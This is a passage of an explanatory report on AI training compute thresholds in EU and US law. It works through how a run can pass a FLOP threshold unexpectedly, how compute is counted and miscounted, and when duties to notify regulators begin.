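# When an AI training run passes a compute threshold it was not planned to reach, and whether the developer must stop or report

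## Compute thresholds in law and the problem of a run that passes one by surprise

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, spent on training an AI model, above which legal duties apply. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written such thresholds into their AI laws, and members of Congress have proposed more. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, not how much work it has done. A developer normally estimates a model's total FLOP before training starts and prepares for any duties that will follow. An unplanned crossing happens when a model that the developer expected to stay below the threshold ends up above it.

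Suppose a developer plans a run of 9×10^25 FLOP under a law whose threshold is 10^26. It has 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and expects the run to achieve 40% of that speed (its utilisation). The cluster performs 25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^19 FLOP per second, so the planned run takes nine million seconds, or about 104 days. On day 104 the model is still improving, and the team extends the run by two weeks, which adds about 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The run passes the threshold during day 116 and ends at about 1.02×10^26 FLOP.

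This developer left itself a margin of only a tenth, extended the run without recalculating its total compute, passed 10^26, and then trained for two more days. It may also have told nobody, and may later have released the model as though the threshold did not apply. A legislature could make any one of these the offence, and depending on its choice, an honest miscount might bring anything from a letter to a heavy penalty.

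### What the count covers, and why laws count compute

Developers train a large language model in stages. First, in pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller scale, that uses selected examples to teach the model a skill or a style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This last stage can take a lot of compute because the model has to generate a great many attempts.

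During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which a run can resume. Checkpoints let the developer stop a run without losing the work, or resume training a finished model months later. The relevant quantity for a law is therefore cumulative training compute, meaning all the computation that the rule counts towards one model, and there is no natural point at which that total becomes final.

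Compute appeals to legislators mainly because it can be estimated early. They worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Anyone who knows how many chips a run will use, and for how many days, can estimate its compute before training begins and keep a running total during training. Spending on chips and electricity also leaves a record in invoices. Compute is also related to capability, since larger runs have, on the whole, produced more capable models.

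Compute is still a loose proxy for what a model can do. Algorithms improve each year, so reaching the same ability takes fewer FLOP, and a small model trained on a large one's answers can gain much of its skill with little compute. A FLOP threshold is best treated as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A model trained with 1.02×10^26 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99×10^26, so the argument for punishing a small accidental overshoot has to rest on something other than added danger, such as the need for a rule that developers cannot bend.

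### The thresholds that legislatures have enacted

| Law | Threshold | Timing | Main consequence of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with duties to notify, assess and mitigate |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In effect since January 2026 | Transparency reports and incident reports, with safety frameworks from large developers |
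| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois | 10^26 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits |

The dates for the three states come from Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary for companies. By those dates, New York's threshold is law but did not yet bind anyone in early December 2026. In Europe, a model that passes 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider may argue that it does not. California's definition expressly adds the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run.

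President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy by requiring developers to report training runs above it to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though states continued to legislate on AI. His administration has since focused on winning an AI race with China and removing rules it considers burdensome, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts.

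The developer knew from its plan that the example run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations on its twelfth day. A run can cross a threshold by accident only if the developer planned for it to finish just below.

### Reporting regimes and licensing regimes

All four laws are reporting regimes that let a developer train any model without permission. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European duties are heavier. A developer that passes the threshold joins a class of companies that must provide documents, assessments and notices.

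A licensing regime forbids an act until an authority approves it. The act might be training a model above the compute threshold, using it inside the company, or releasing it to the public. The consequences of an unplanned crossing depend heavily on which act requires approval.

If the law only requires reporting, the developer in the example did not break it on day 116. It acquired duties that day, and can breach them only later, by missing a deadline or publishing nothing. (When the deadline starts to run depends on the wording of each law.) If the law requires a license to release a model, crossing the threshold is also lawful as long as the developer applies before release, though the wait may be costly. If the law requires a license for the training itself, the developer breaks the law by crossing the threshold without one, even if nobody has checked the compute count yet, and applying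 late cannot undo the breach.

By December 2026, the United States had no federal statute on AI licensing or on frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable ones. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to models before release and states that the framework authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord the heads of the largest AI companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary.

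In practice, regulation has been rougher than these texts suggest. In June the government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks (AFP, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

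### Do any of the pending bills license training?

That Senate bill is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It comes nearest to licensing in the ordinary sense. Independent verification organisations would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues describe the approval as a condition of release, so the developer in the example could pass 10^26, finish its run and store the weights without seeking approval.

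The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who published an outline two weeks before the draft (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

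Under the draft's most relevant clause, which concerns pace, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, could require a company to set and keep to limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", as quoted by Hashim and colleagues. Compute is the most obvious input. If CAISI imposed a compute limit on a developer under this clause, an overshoot would itself be a breach. The draft therefore comes closer to controlling training than any of its rivals, but it would not create a general requirement for a licence to train above some number of FLOP. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary's emergency power to order a halt would take effect almost immediately.

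Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first of the FRONTIER Act's two versions in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that under this version any developer that trains a model past 10^26 operations becomes a "frontier developer" and must meet transparency and incident reporting requirements. Passing the threshold does not itself trigger a prohibition. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines catastrophic risk to include developing and storing a model, as well as deploying it, where these could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Duties that depend on catastrophic risk can therefore apply to a model still in training.

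Trahan set out a revised version on 19 November. The main change that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes is that stricter state laws would remain in force. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three congressional proposals. It has no binding federal safety standards, though like the other two it would let the government block dangerous models.

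Anthropic's own draft bill, which it circulated to congressional offices in October, would instead limit government power. The Commerce Department could stop a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent danger of harm on roughly the scale just described. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that no other federal agency or officer could independently halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft would not license training, and it would close off some of the ways the government might interrupt it.

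Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill would leave the government with less legal power to prevent a dangerous release than it has today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because ideas about pacing were too new to put into legislative language. His statement appears in thezvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

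None of the four requires a licence for training itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved closer to that idea on 30 November, when he published an outline of possible legislation. It includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it also includes a power to prevent training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up. Because those limits are based on capability, a developer could reach one at any FLOP count, with no warning from its compute log.

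Other proposals place the permission requirement elsewhere. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to review a model before release, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline (MeriTalk). Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the companies themselves through federal charters modelled on those of national banks (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendation that the state be able to cap the compute a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. That cap would apply to an activity, not to the total compute used for one model.

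The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, uses dollar thresholds instead of FLOP. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and which earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast). A run can also cross a cost threshold unexpectedly. The planned run in the example uses 62.5 million chip-hours, which cost exactly $100 million at $1.60 an hour, so a small change in the market price can put the same run above or below the threshold.

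It is doubtful that any of this will become law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers both the scope and the timing of any statute uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

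Anthropic's draft also set its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on X on 17 October. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November, after Amodei's outline appeared, he argued that the threshold was about 100 times too low to mark the frontier, since the leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, and that the cost of complying would favour the best-funded laboratories (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

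Because compute tracks ability only loosely, a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models. Under California's law, training one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the transparency reports the law requires for each new frontier model would not cover models the same company trains below the threshold, however capable they are.

Sacks's better point is the word "eventually". Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, wherever it starts. A revenue test can solve much of that problem without changing the compute threshold. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the federal draft Obernolte released in June applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million. The state laws, by contrast, use revenue only to identify the "large" developers that have extra duties. With a revenue minimum like the federal draft's,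 a low compute threshold need not affect a startup with few customers.

The level of the threshold also determines which developers are likely to pass it by accident. A cluster of 2,500 chips, a tenth the size of the one in the example, would pass 10^25 on day 116 of a run planned to end on day 104. Developers of that size probably keep less careful compute records than the largest laboratories, and they would have fewer lawyers to consult if a run used more compute than planned. A threshold of 10^26 affects fewer, better-equipped developers, though a model that one of them finished just below the threshold might still cross it after more training.

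### Four legal standards of fault

How a law treats the developer in the example depends on its standard of fault. Under strict liability, the developer is liable for a breach whatever it knew and however careful it was. Under a negligence standard, it is liable only if it failed to take the care a reasonable developer would have taken in the same position. Under a knowledge standard, it is liable only if it knew that the total had passed 10^26 or was practically certain to. If the law provides an affirmative defence, the developer can be excused for a breach by raising and proving that defence.

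If the law forbids the crossing and liability is strict, the developer is liable from day 116, and its reasons affect only the size of the penalty. Under a negligence standard, the inquiry would cover whether anyone recomputed the total when the team extended the run on day 104, and whether the earlier planning was sensible to allow a margin of only a tenth given how uncertain utilisation is. A knowledge standard would clear a team that never looked at its running total, and so reward poor record-keeping, although courts in many settings treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

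An affirmative defence puts the burden of proof on the developer. The logs, forecasts and messages about the extension are all on the developer's servers, and a regulator that had to prove carelessness would start with almost none of them. To use the defence, the developer would need good records showing how the run came to pass the threshold.

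## How a training run ends up above the threshold

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to calculate a model's FLOP total with either of two formulas. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The formulas use different records and can give different totals, so a model planned to finish just under a threshold by one formula may be over it by the other.

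### Counting by hardware and counting by tokens

The hardware formula from the earlier example multiplies the number of chips by their running time in seconds, peak speed and utilisation. A larger cluster might have 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100. At 35% utilisation, it would perform about 1.5×10^24 FLOP a day, so a run planned to use 9×10^25 FLOP would take about 60 days.

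The token formula estimates training compute without any information about chips. For each token (a word or a piece of one) in the training data, the computer makes two passes through the model. The forward pass produces a prediction and takes about two operations per parameter (roughly, one of the model's weights). The backward pass calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about four. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 5×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 9×10^25 FLOP, so the 60-day plan could be for a model of that size.

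This shortcut suits a dense transformer, the common language-model design that uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are active for each token, and the developer should count only those. Long training texts also add some compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the shortcut against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed calculation. If the 60-day plan's estimate of 9×10^25 were also 6% too low, the correction would use up just over half of the gap to 10^26.

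Utilisation is a major source of uncertainty in the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, so over 60 days the cluster would perform between 5.1×10^25 and 1.5×10^26 FLOP. In its guide *Estimation*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, prefers counting operations for this reason when the necessary details are public.

A developer that measures its own utilisation for the hardware-count formula should use model FLOP utilisation, which compares the tokens the cluster processes per second with the most it could process at peak speed. Chip-monitoring software commonly reports a different figure, the share of time in which a chip was doing any work at all. If an engineer put a reading of 90% from that software into the formula, the 60-day run would appear to have used 2.3×10^26 FLOP. Engineers usually calculate model FLOP utilisation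 from the token formula, in which case the hardware count is not an independent check on the token count.

Number formats cause a similar error. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and chips typically run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. If a team switches to 8-bit arithmetic and measures utilisation against the new peak speed, but leaves the old peak speed in its spreadsheet, the spreadsheet will show about half the true total.

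### Running longer, or faster, than planned

If the team extends this run, as the developer in the earlier example did, another 6.7 days at the same pace will add 10^25 FLOP and take the total past 10^26 during day 67. By the token formula, the extension amounts to training on 3.3 trillion more tokens.

A one-week extension would not look unusual in this industry. Epoch AI estimates that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Someone has to decide to keep 50,000 expensive chips on the job instead of moving them to the next one, but that person can think in days and dollars and accidentally overlook the FLOP total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title, point out that companies plan large runs carefully because of what they cost, and so have a strong incentive to estimate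 compute beforehand. That is persuasive for the original plan, but an extension probably gets a quicker review.

A less obvious cause is underestimated utilisation. Suppose the engineers remove a bottleneck in moving data between chips, and the cluster reaches 40% utilisation instead of the planned 35%. It then performs 1.7×10^24 FLOP a day, or about 1.03×10^26 over sixty days, and the run passes the threshold during day 59. Any utilisation above 39% would have put the run over the threshold within those sixty days.

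Higher utilisation raises a run's total compute only if the developer fixed the run's length in days. A job set to stop after 30 trillion tokens uses 9×10^25 FLOP at any utilisation, and at 40% it finishes sooner, during day 53. Developers usually fix the number of tokens for large language-model runs, because the training software shrinks its adjustments to the weights on a schedule that ends at a planned step. They are more likely to fix the time if they have rented a cluster for a set period or promised a release date.

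The developer whose run finishes on day 53 still has a week of reserved cluster time. If it uses that week for more training, it crosses the threshold on day 59, but now because somebody chose to continue. Hardware failures slightly reduce the compute a run uses in a given time. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation during Llama 3's training by about 1%.

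### Adding training to a finished model

A model that finished pretraining at 9×10^25 needs only 11% more compute to reach 10^26. Until recently, post-training seldom added that much. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because re-measuring a model after every round of fine-tuning would be burdensome and change the total little.

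Some kinds of post-training still use very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5×10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. The original training had used 4×10^25 FLOP. A developer that had already used 9×10^25 FLOP could repeat that tuning thousands of times without reaching the threshold.

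Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o1-high probably used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining its base model. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, it puts the figure at about a fifth. It also reports that compute for reinforcement learning had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. One tenfold increase from 10% is enough for reinforcement learning to match pretraining. Growth at that rate cannot continue for long afterward, because it would require bigger clusters.

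By 2026 at least one developer had gone well past that point. Cursor, which makes coding software, took Kimi K2.5, a finished model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further in two phases. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the first as continued pretraining, to improve the model's knowledge and latent coding ability, and the second as large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* gives a reason to do both, which is that better results in pretraining led to better results from the reinforcement learning that followed. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own work. The figure is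 rough, and Cursor gave it while defending itself for not having credited Kimi, but it implies that the added training used about three times as much compute as the original.

The table applies these proportions to a model that had finished its earlier training at 9×10^25 FLOP.

| Added training | Compute relative to earlier training | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fine-tuning in 2024 | about 1% | 9.1×10^25 |
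| Reinforcement learning on the scale of o1-high | under 10% | under 9.9×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | 1.08×10^26 |
| Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning on the scale of Composer 2 | about 300% | 3.6×10^26 |

A developer that plans to end pretraining at 9×10^25 operations and then add modern reinforcement learning has in effect planned to cross the threshold. A developer can call the crossing unplanned only if it intended to stop after light fine-tuning and later changed its mind, and even then it chose to do the extra training.

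Compute is also easier to miscount in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because each token the model generates in its attempts requires a forward pass, in addition to the compute used to learn from it. For the 500-billion-parameter model, generating a token takes about 10^12 FLOP and learning from it takes another 3×10^12. Attempts totalling 2.5 trillion tokens therefore use 10^25 FLOP and bring the model's total to the threshold. A developer that logs only the learning would record 7.5×10^24 FLOP and put the total at 9.75×10^25.

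The gap can be far larger. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the board game Go. Choosing each move in its practice games took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. They argue that the compute used to generate such data should count, because the practice games depend on the model's state at the time and have little value for training any other model.

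Where one company continues another's model, it has logs only for its own share. The Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model, so the second company needs the first one's total, which may be unpublished. It will then have to estimate part of its own count from outside. (The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Composer 2, on Robinson's figure, would pass that mark nine times over.)

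### Disagreement over what counts

The compute total can also change without any further computation, if someone decides that a category of work counts toward it. The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, offers narrower principles.

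To save memory, software often discards intermediate results during the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. Both bodies exclude this repeated work from the count because it does nothing for the model's abilities. If the software repeated the whole forward pass, the chips would perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The 9×10^25 run would then involve about 1.2×10^26 operations, and an inspector who counted every operation the chips performed would conclude that the run had crossed the threshold.

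The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission also broadly agree that abandoned work does not count. The Forum excludes discarded versions and branches of a model. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research. The excluded compute can be large relative to the compute that counts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes trying four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in parallel, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours. If a developer kept only the best of four such attempts, three-quarters of the compute would not count.

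Restarts are harder to classify, and neither list mentions them. Suppose training goes wrong on day 40 and the team returns to the checkpoint from day 35. The five lost days used 7.5×10^24 FLOP. If this happened twice and the team then completed the planned run, the total compute used would be 1.05×10^26 FLOP, although only 9×10^25 FLOP went into the final model. The better reading of both lists is that the lost days don't count, because their updates did not contribute to the final weights. But the Commission counts the training behind any weights that a developer merges into the final model. If the team later averaged the abandoned weights into the surviving ones, it would have to count the lost days too.

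The main disagreement is over synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another. The Commission counts the forward passes that generated the data unless the data is publicly accessible. It includes rejected samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would leave out data that could be reused to train other models, though they concede that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about 25% as much compute as the model's pretraining budget. At that proportion, the 60-day run would total 9×10^25 without synthetic data and 1.13×10^26 with it.

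Rules can also change while a model is in development. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that the Commission's spring draft guidelines favoured counting the compute used to train teacher models, and supports that position. The final guidelines of July 2025 exempt that compute.

A change of this kind is the clearest case of a run passing the threshold without a decision to train more. In the other cases, someone chose to extend the run, add a stage, or keep a faster cluster running until its reservation ended. The developer may not have realised how that choice would affect the total, so passing the threshold may still be a surprise, but the developer could have checked the total when the choice was made.

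### How far off an estimate can be

The Commission's guidelines allow a provider to estimate compute by any method, so long as the estimate is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. One reason the Commission gives is that compute is hard to estimate before training is complete.

That margin is for Europe's threshold of 10^25, but the proportions are the same at 10^26. With a 30% error either way, an estimate of 9×10^25 covers everything from 6.3×10^25 to 1.17×10^26, so the run could end up above the threshold. To be sure of staying below it, the developer needs an estimate under 10^26 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7×10^25, which is nearly a quarter less compute than the threshold allows. On the example cluster, that means planning for 51 days.

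The tolerance does not raise the threshold. If a provider estimates 9×10^24 in good faith and then uses 1.05×10^25, its estimate is accurate enough for the Commission, but its model is still over the threshold. Whether the law should excuse the miscount is a separate question from whether the estimate was reasonable.

The uncertainty also shrinks as the run goes on, because the developer can replace forecasts with measurements. Suppose it can measure past compute to within 5%, the tolerance the Frontier Model Forum recommends for shortcuts in the arithmetic, and forecast the remainder to within 30%. On day 30 of the 60-day plan, the highest plausible final total is about 1.06×10^26. By day 46 that maximum is below 10^26, so the developer can rule out crossing the threshold unless it changes the plan. A wide margin is therefore much harder to defend in the last two weeks than before training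 starts.

The choice of formula also adds uncertainty. Erben and colleagues compared the hardware and token estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose the token estimate for the 60-day run were 9×10^25 and the hardware estimate were 1.4 times higher, or 1.26×10^26. Erben and colleagues propose requiring both estimates and taking the geometric mean, here 1.06×10^26, which would put the developer above the threshold.

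They also suggest that developers need not track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, since thresholds work on the scale of a factor of ten. This is sensible for choosing which models to examine. But 20% is about twice the gap in the example, so those operations alone could take a developer over the threshold. A law that punished crossing the threshold would need a more precise count than one that used it to choose which models to examine.

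### Records that show the running total

Developers already have most of the evidence because they need it to run the job. The run configuration, the file of settings that the training software reads at the start, gives the model's size, the number of tokens in each batch and the planned number of steps. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model processes 50 million tokens per step. The planned 30 trillion tokens then take 600,000 steps. Each step uses 1.5×10^20 FLOP, so the total would reach 10^26 FLOP at step 666,667. The developer can calculate that step before training begins and set an alarm for it. The alarm would also flag an extension on the day someone entered a new final step in the configuration.

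Logs show what happened during a training run, which may differ from what the developer intended in the configuration. Job logs record which chips worked on which task, and for how long. Token counts show how much data the model processed, although a team has to decide how to treat data that the software processed twice after a crash. For the hardware formula, Erben and colleagues ask for utilisation logs for the whole of training and the chips' peak speed in the number format used. They would accept cluster-wide averages, because at 100,000 chips some part of the hardware fails about every half hour and individual logs become unmanageable. The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

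The logs are much less useful if they do not record each job's purpose. Hardware records cannot separate two processes sharing a chip, so a developer that runs experiments, evaluations and reinforcement learning on the same machines may know its total activity but not how much of it belongs to the model. The developer can avoid this by labeling every job with its model and purpose when the job starts. The labels also let it recalculate the total under a different rule, such as one that counts synthetic data.

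A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the European threshold. Erben and colleagues judge that developers usually have high-confidence estimates of a model's compute shortly before pretraining starts, when they commit the chips. They warn that the idea of a single starting point no longer applies when a model receives continuous updates or large-scale post-training. In those cases, the useful record is a running total of the compute used to train the weights across all jobs, including any compute inherited from another company's model.

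Outsiders can partly check a developer's compute total. Cloud providers' billing and performance data put an upper limit on how much compute a customer could have used, and investigators can also estimate it from electricity consumption. These sources could expose a missing run or a badly wrong total, but they are too coarse to distinguish 9.9×10^25 operations from 1.01×10^26. The regulator depends on the developer's logs for that.

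## When the duty to notify begins under AI laws

A notification rule has to specify which event starts the notice period and how long the period lasts. For an unplanned crossing, the choice of event often matters more. The run on 50,000 chips from the last section was planned to use 9×10^25 FLOP over 60 days. If the team decided on day 60 to train for ten more days, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP during day 67 and end on day 70 at about 1.05×10^26. If a law allowed two weeks from the crossing, the notice could arrive on day 81, eleven days after training had finished. If the team instead kept the chips running until the deadline, it would add 2.1×10^25 FLOP in those two weeks, twice the margin between its original plan and the threshold.

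### Europe's two triggers

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The Act presumes that a model meets this condition above 10^25 FLOP. The quoted wording is from the Commission's *Article 52* page, which reproduces the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. Two weeks is the outer limit, so a provider that could have notified the Commission on the third day but waited until the fourteenth has arguably notified late.

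The 50,000-chip run would have passed 10^25 FLOP even as planned, so an example of an unplanned crossing of Europe's threshold needs a smaller cluster. Suppose a developer uses 5,000 of the same chips on the same schedule, so every total is a tenth as large. It plans to use 9×10^24 FLOP, extends the run on day 60, passes 10^25 during day 67 and stops on day 70.

If the team recalculated its total when it approved the extension, it knew on day 60 that the model would pass the threshold, and its notice is due by day 74. If nobody recalculated, the provider and the Commission could disagree about what "known" means, because Article 52 does not specify who must know or how certain they must be. An engineer who enters a new final step in the run's settings has chosen the total, whether or not anyone converts it into FLOP, and the Commission could reasonably treat that as knowledge. The provider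 could reply that nobody in the company was aware of the figure until much later.

That argument only helps the provider until day 67, when the run crosses the threshold. The 14-day notification period then starts whether or not the provider knows, so a provider that discovers the crossing on day 100 is already 19 days late.

The Act expects early notice because, according to Recital 112 of its explanatory preamble, training takes "considerable planning", including an upfront allocation of compute, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider should estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run begins and notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below, the provider should closely monitor actual and expected compute for the rest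 of training and for as long as the model exists. The recital describes a run that follows its plan, so when a run is extended beyond its plan, the provider relies mainly on this monitoring to detect a crossing.

The guidelines also seem to require less certainty than the Act does. Under them, notice may be due before training is complete if the provider can reasonably foresee that the threshold is "reasonably likely to be met". When the 5,000-chip developer starts its run with a best estimate of 9×10^24, it doesn't know that it will pass 10^25, and few people would call that reasonably likely. By day 50, the model may still be improving, the chips may be free for another fortnight, and the team may be leaning towards an extension. The guidelines could then require notice by day 64, before the crossing and only four days after the formal decision. A provider that relied on the Act's narrower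 wording might win in the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means, but it could avoid the dispute by sending the notice.

Notifying early adds little legal burden, because the extra duties for systemic-risk models begin when the model meets the condition, whenever the notice arrives. Under the guidelines, the notice should include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and how the provider estimated it. The extended run finishes at 1.047×10^25, which rounds to 1.0×10^25, so the figure alone would not show that the model had passed the threshold. The provider may attach arguments that its model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, also encourages informal contact during training, so a provider with an estimate near the threshold can raise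 it before any deadline begins.

The duty to notify under Article 52 can also begin long after release, because the Commission treats any further development by the provider after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model. If the developer had released its model at 9×10^24 FLOP and six months later added enough reinforcement learning to pass the threshold, it would have to notify then.

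A company that modifies another developer's systemic-risk model must also notify if it passes the one-third mark described earlier, because it then becomes a provider. If the company cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the mark at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. The 5,000-chip cluster would reach that on day 23, and a team that thought it was only fine-tuning might not be tracking the total.

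These rules have changed little since 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, appears to have left Article 52 unchanged, since the Commission's copy of the Act marks amended passages and marks none there. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but its description matches the 2025 document, and it mentions no new rule on notification.

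The threshold could change, since the Act lets the Commission adjust it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. If the Commission lowered the threshold, a finished model could exceed it without further training.

### Does the duty begin before a model is on the market?

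The EU AI Act's definitions suggest that the duty to notify under Article 52 does not begin until a model is released. A provider is someone who develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. The definition of such a model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, a company that is still training a model is not yet a provider, and the model does not yet count as general-purpose.

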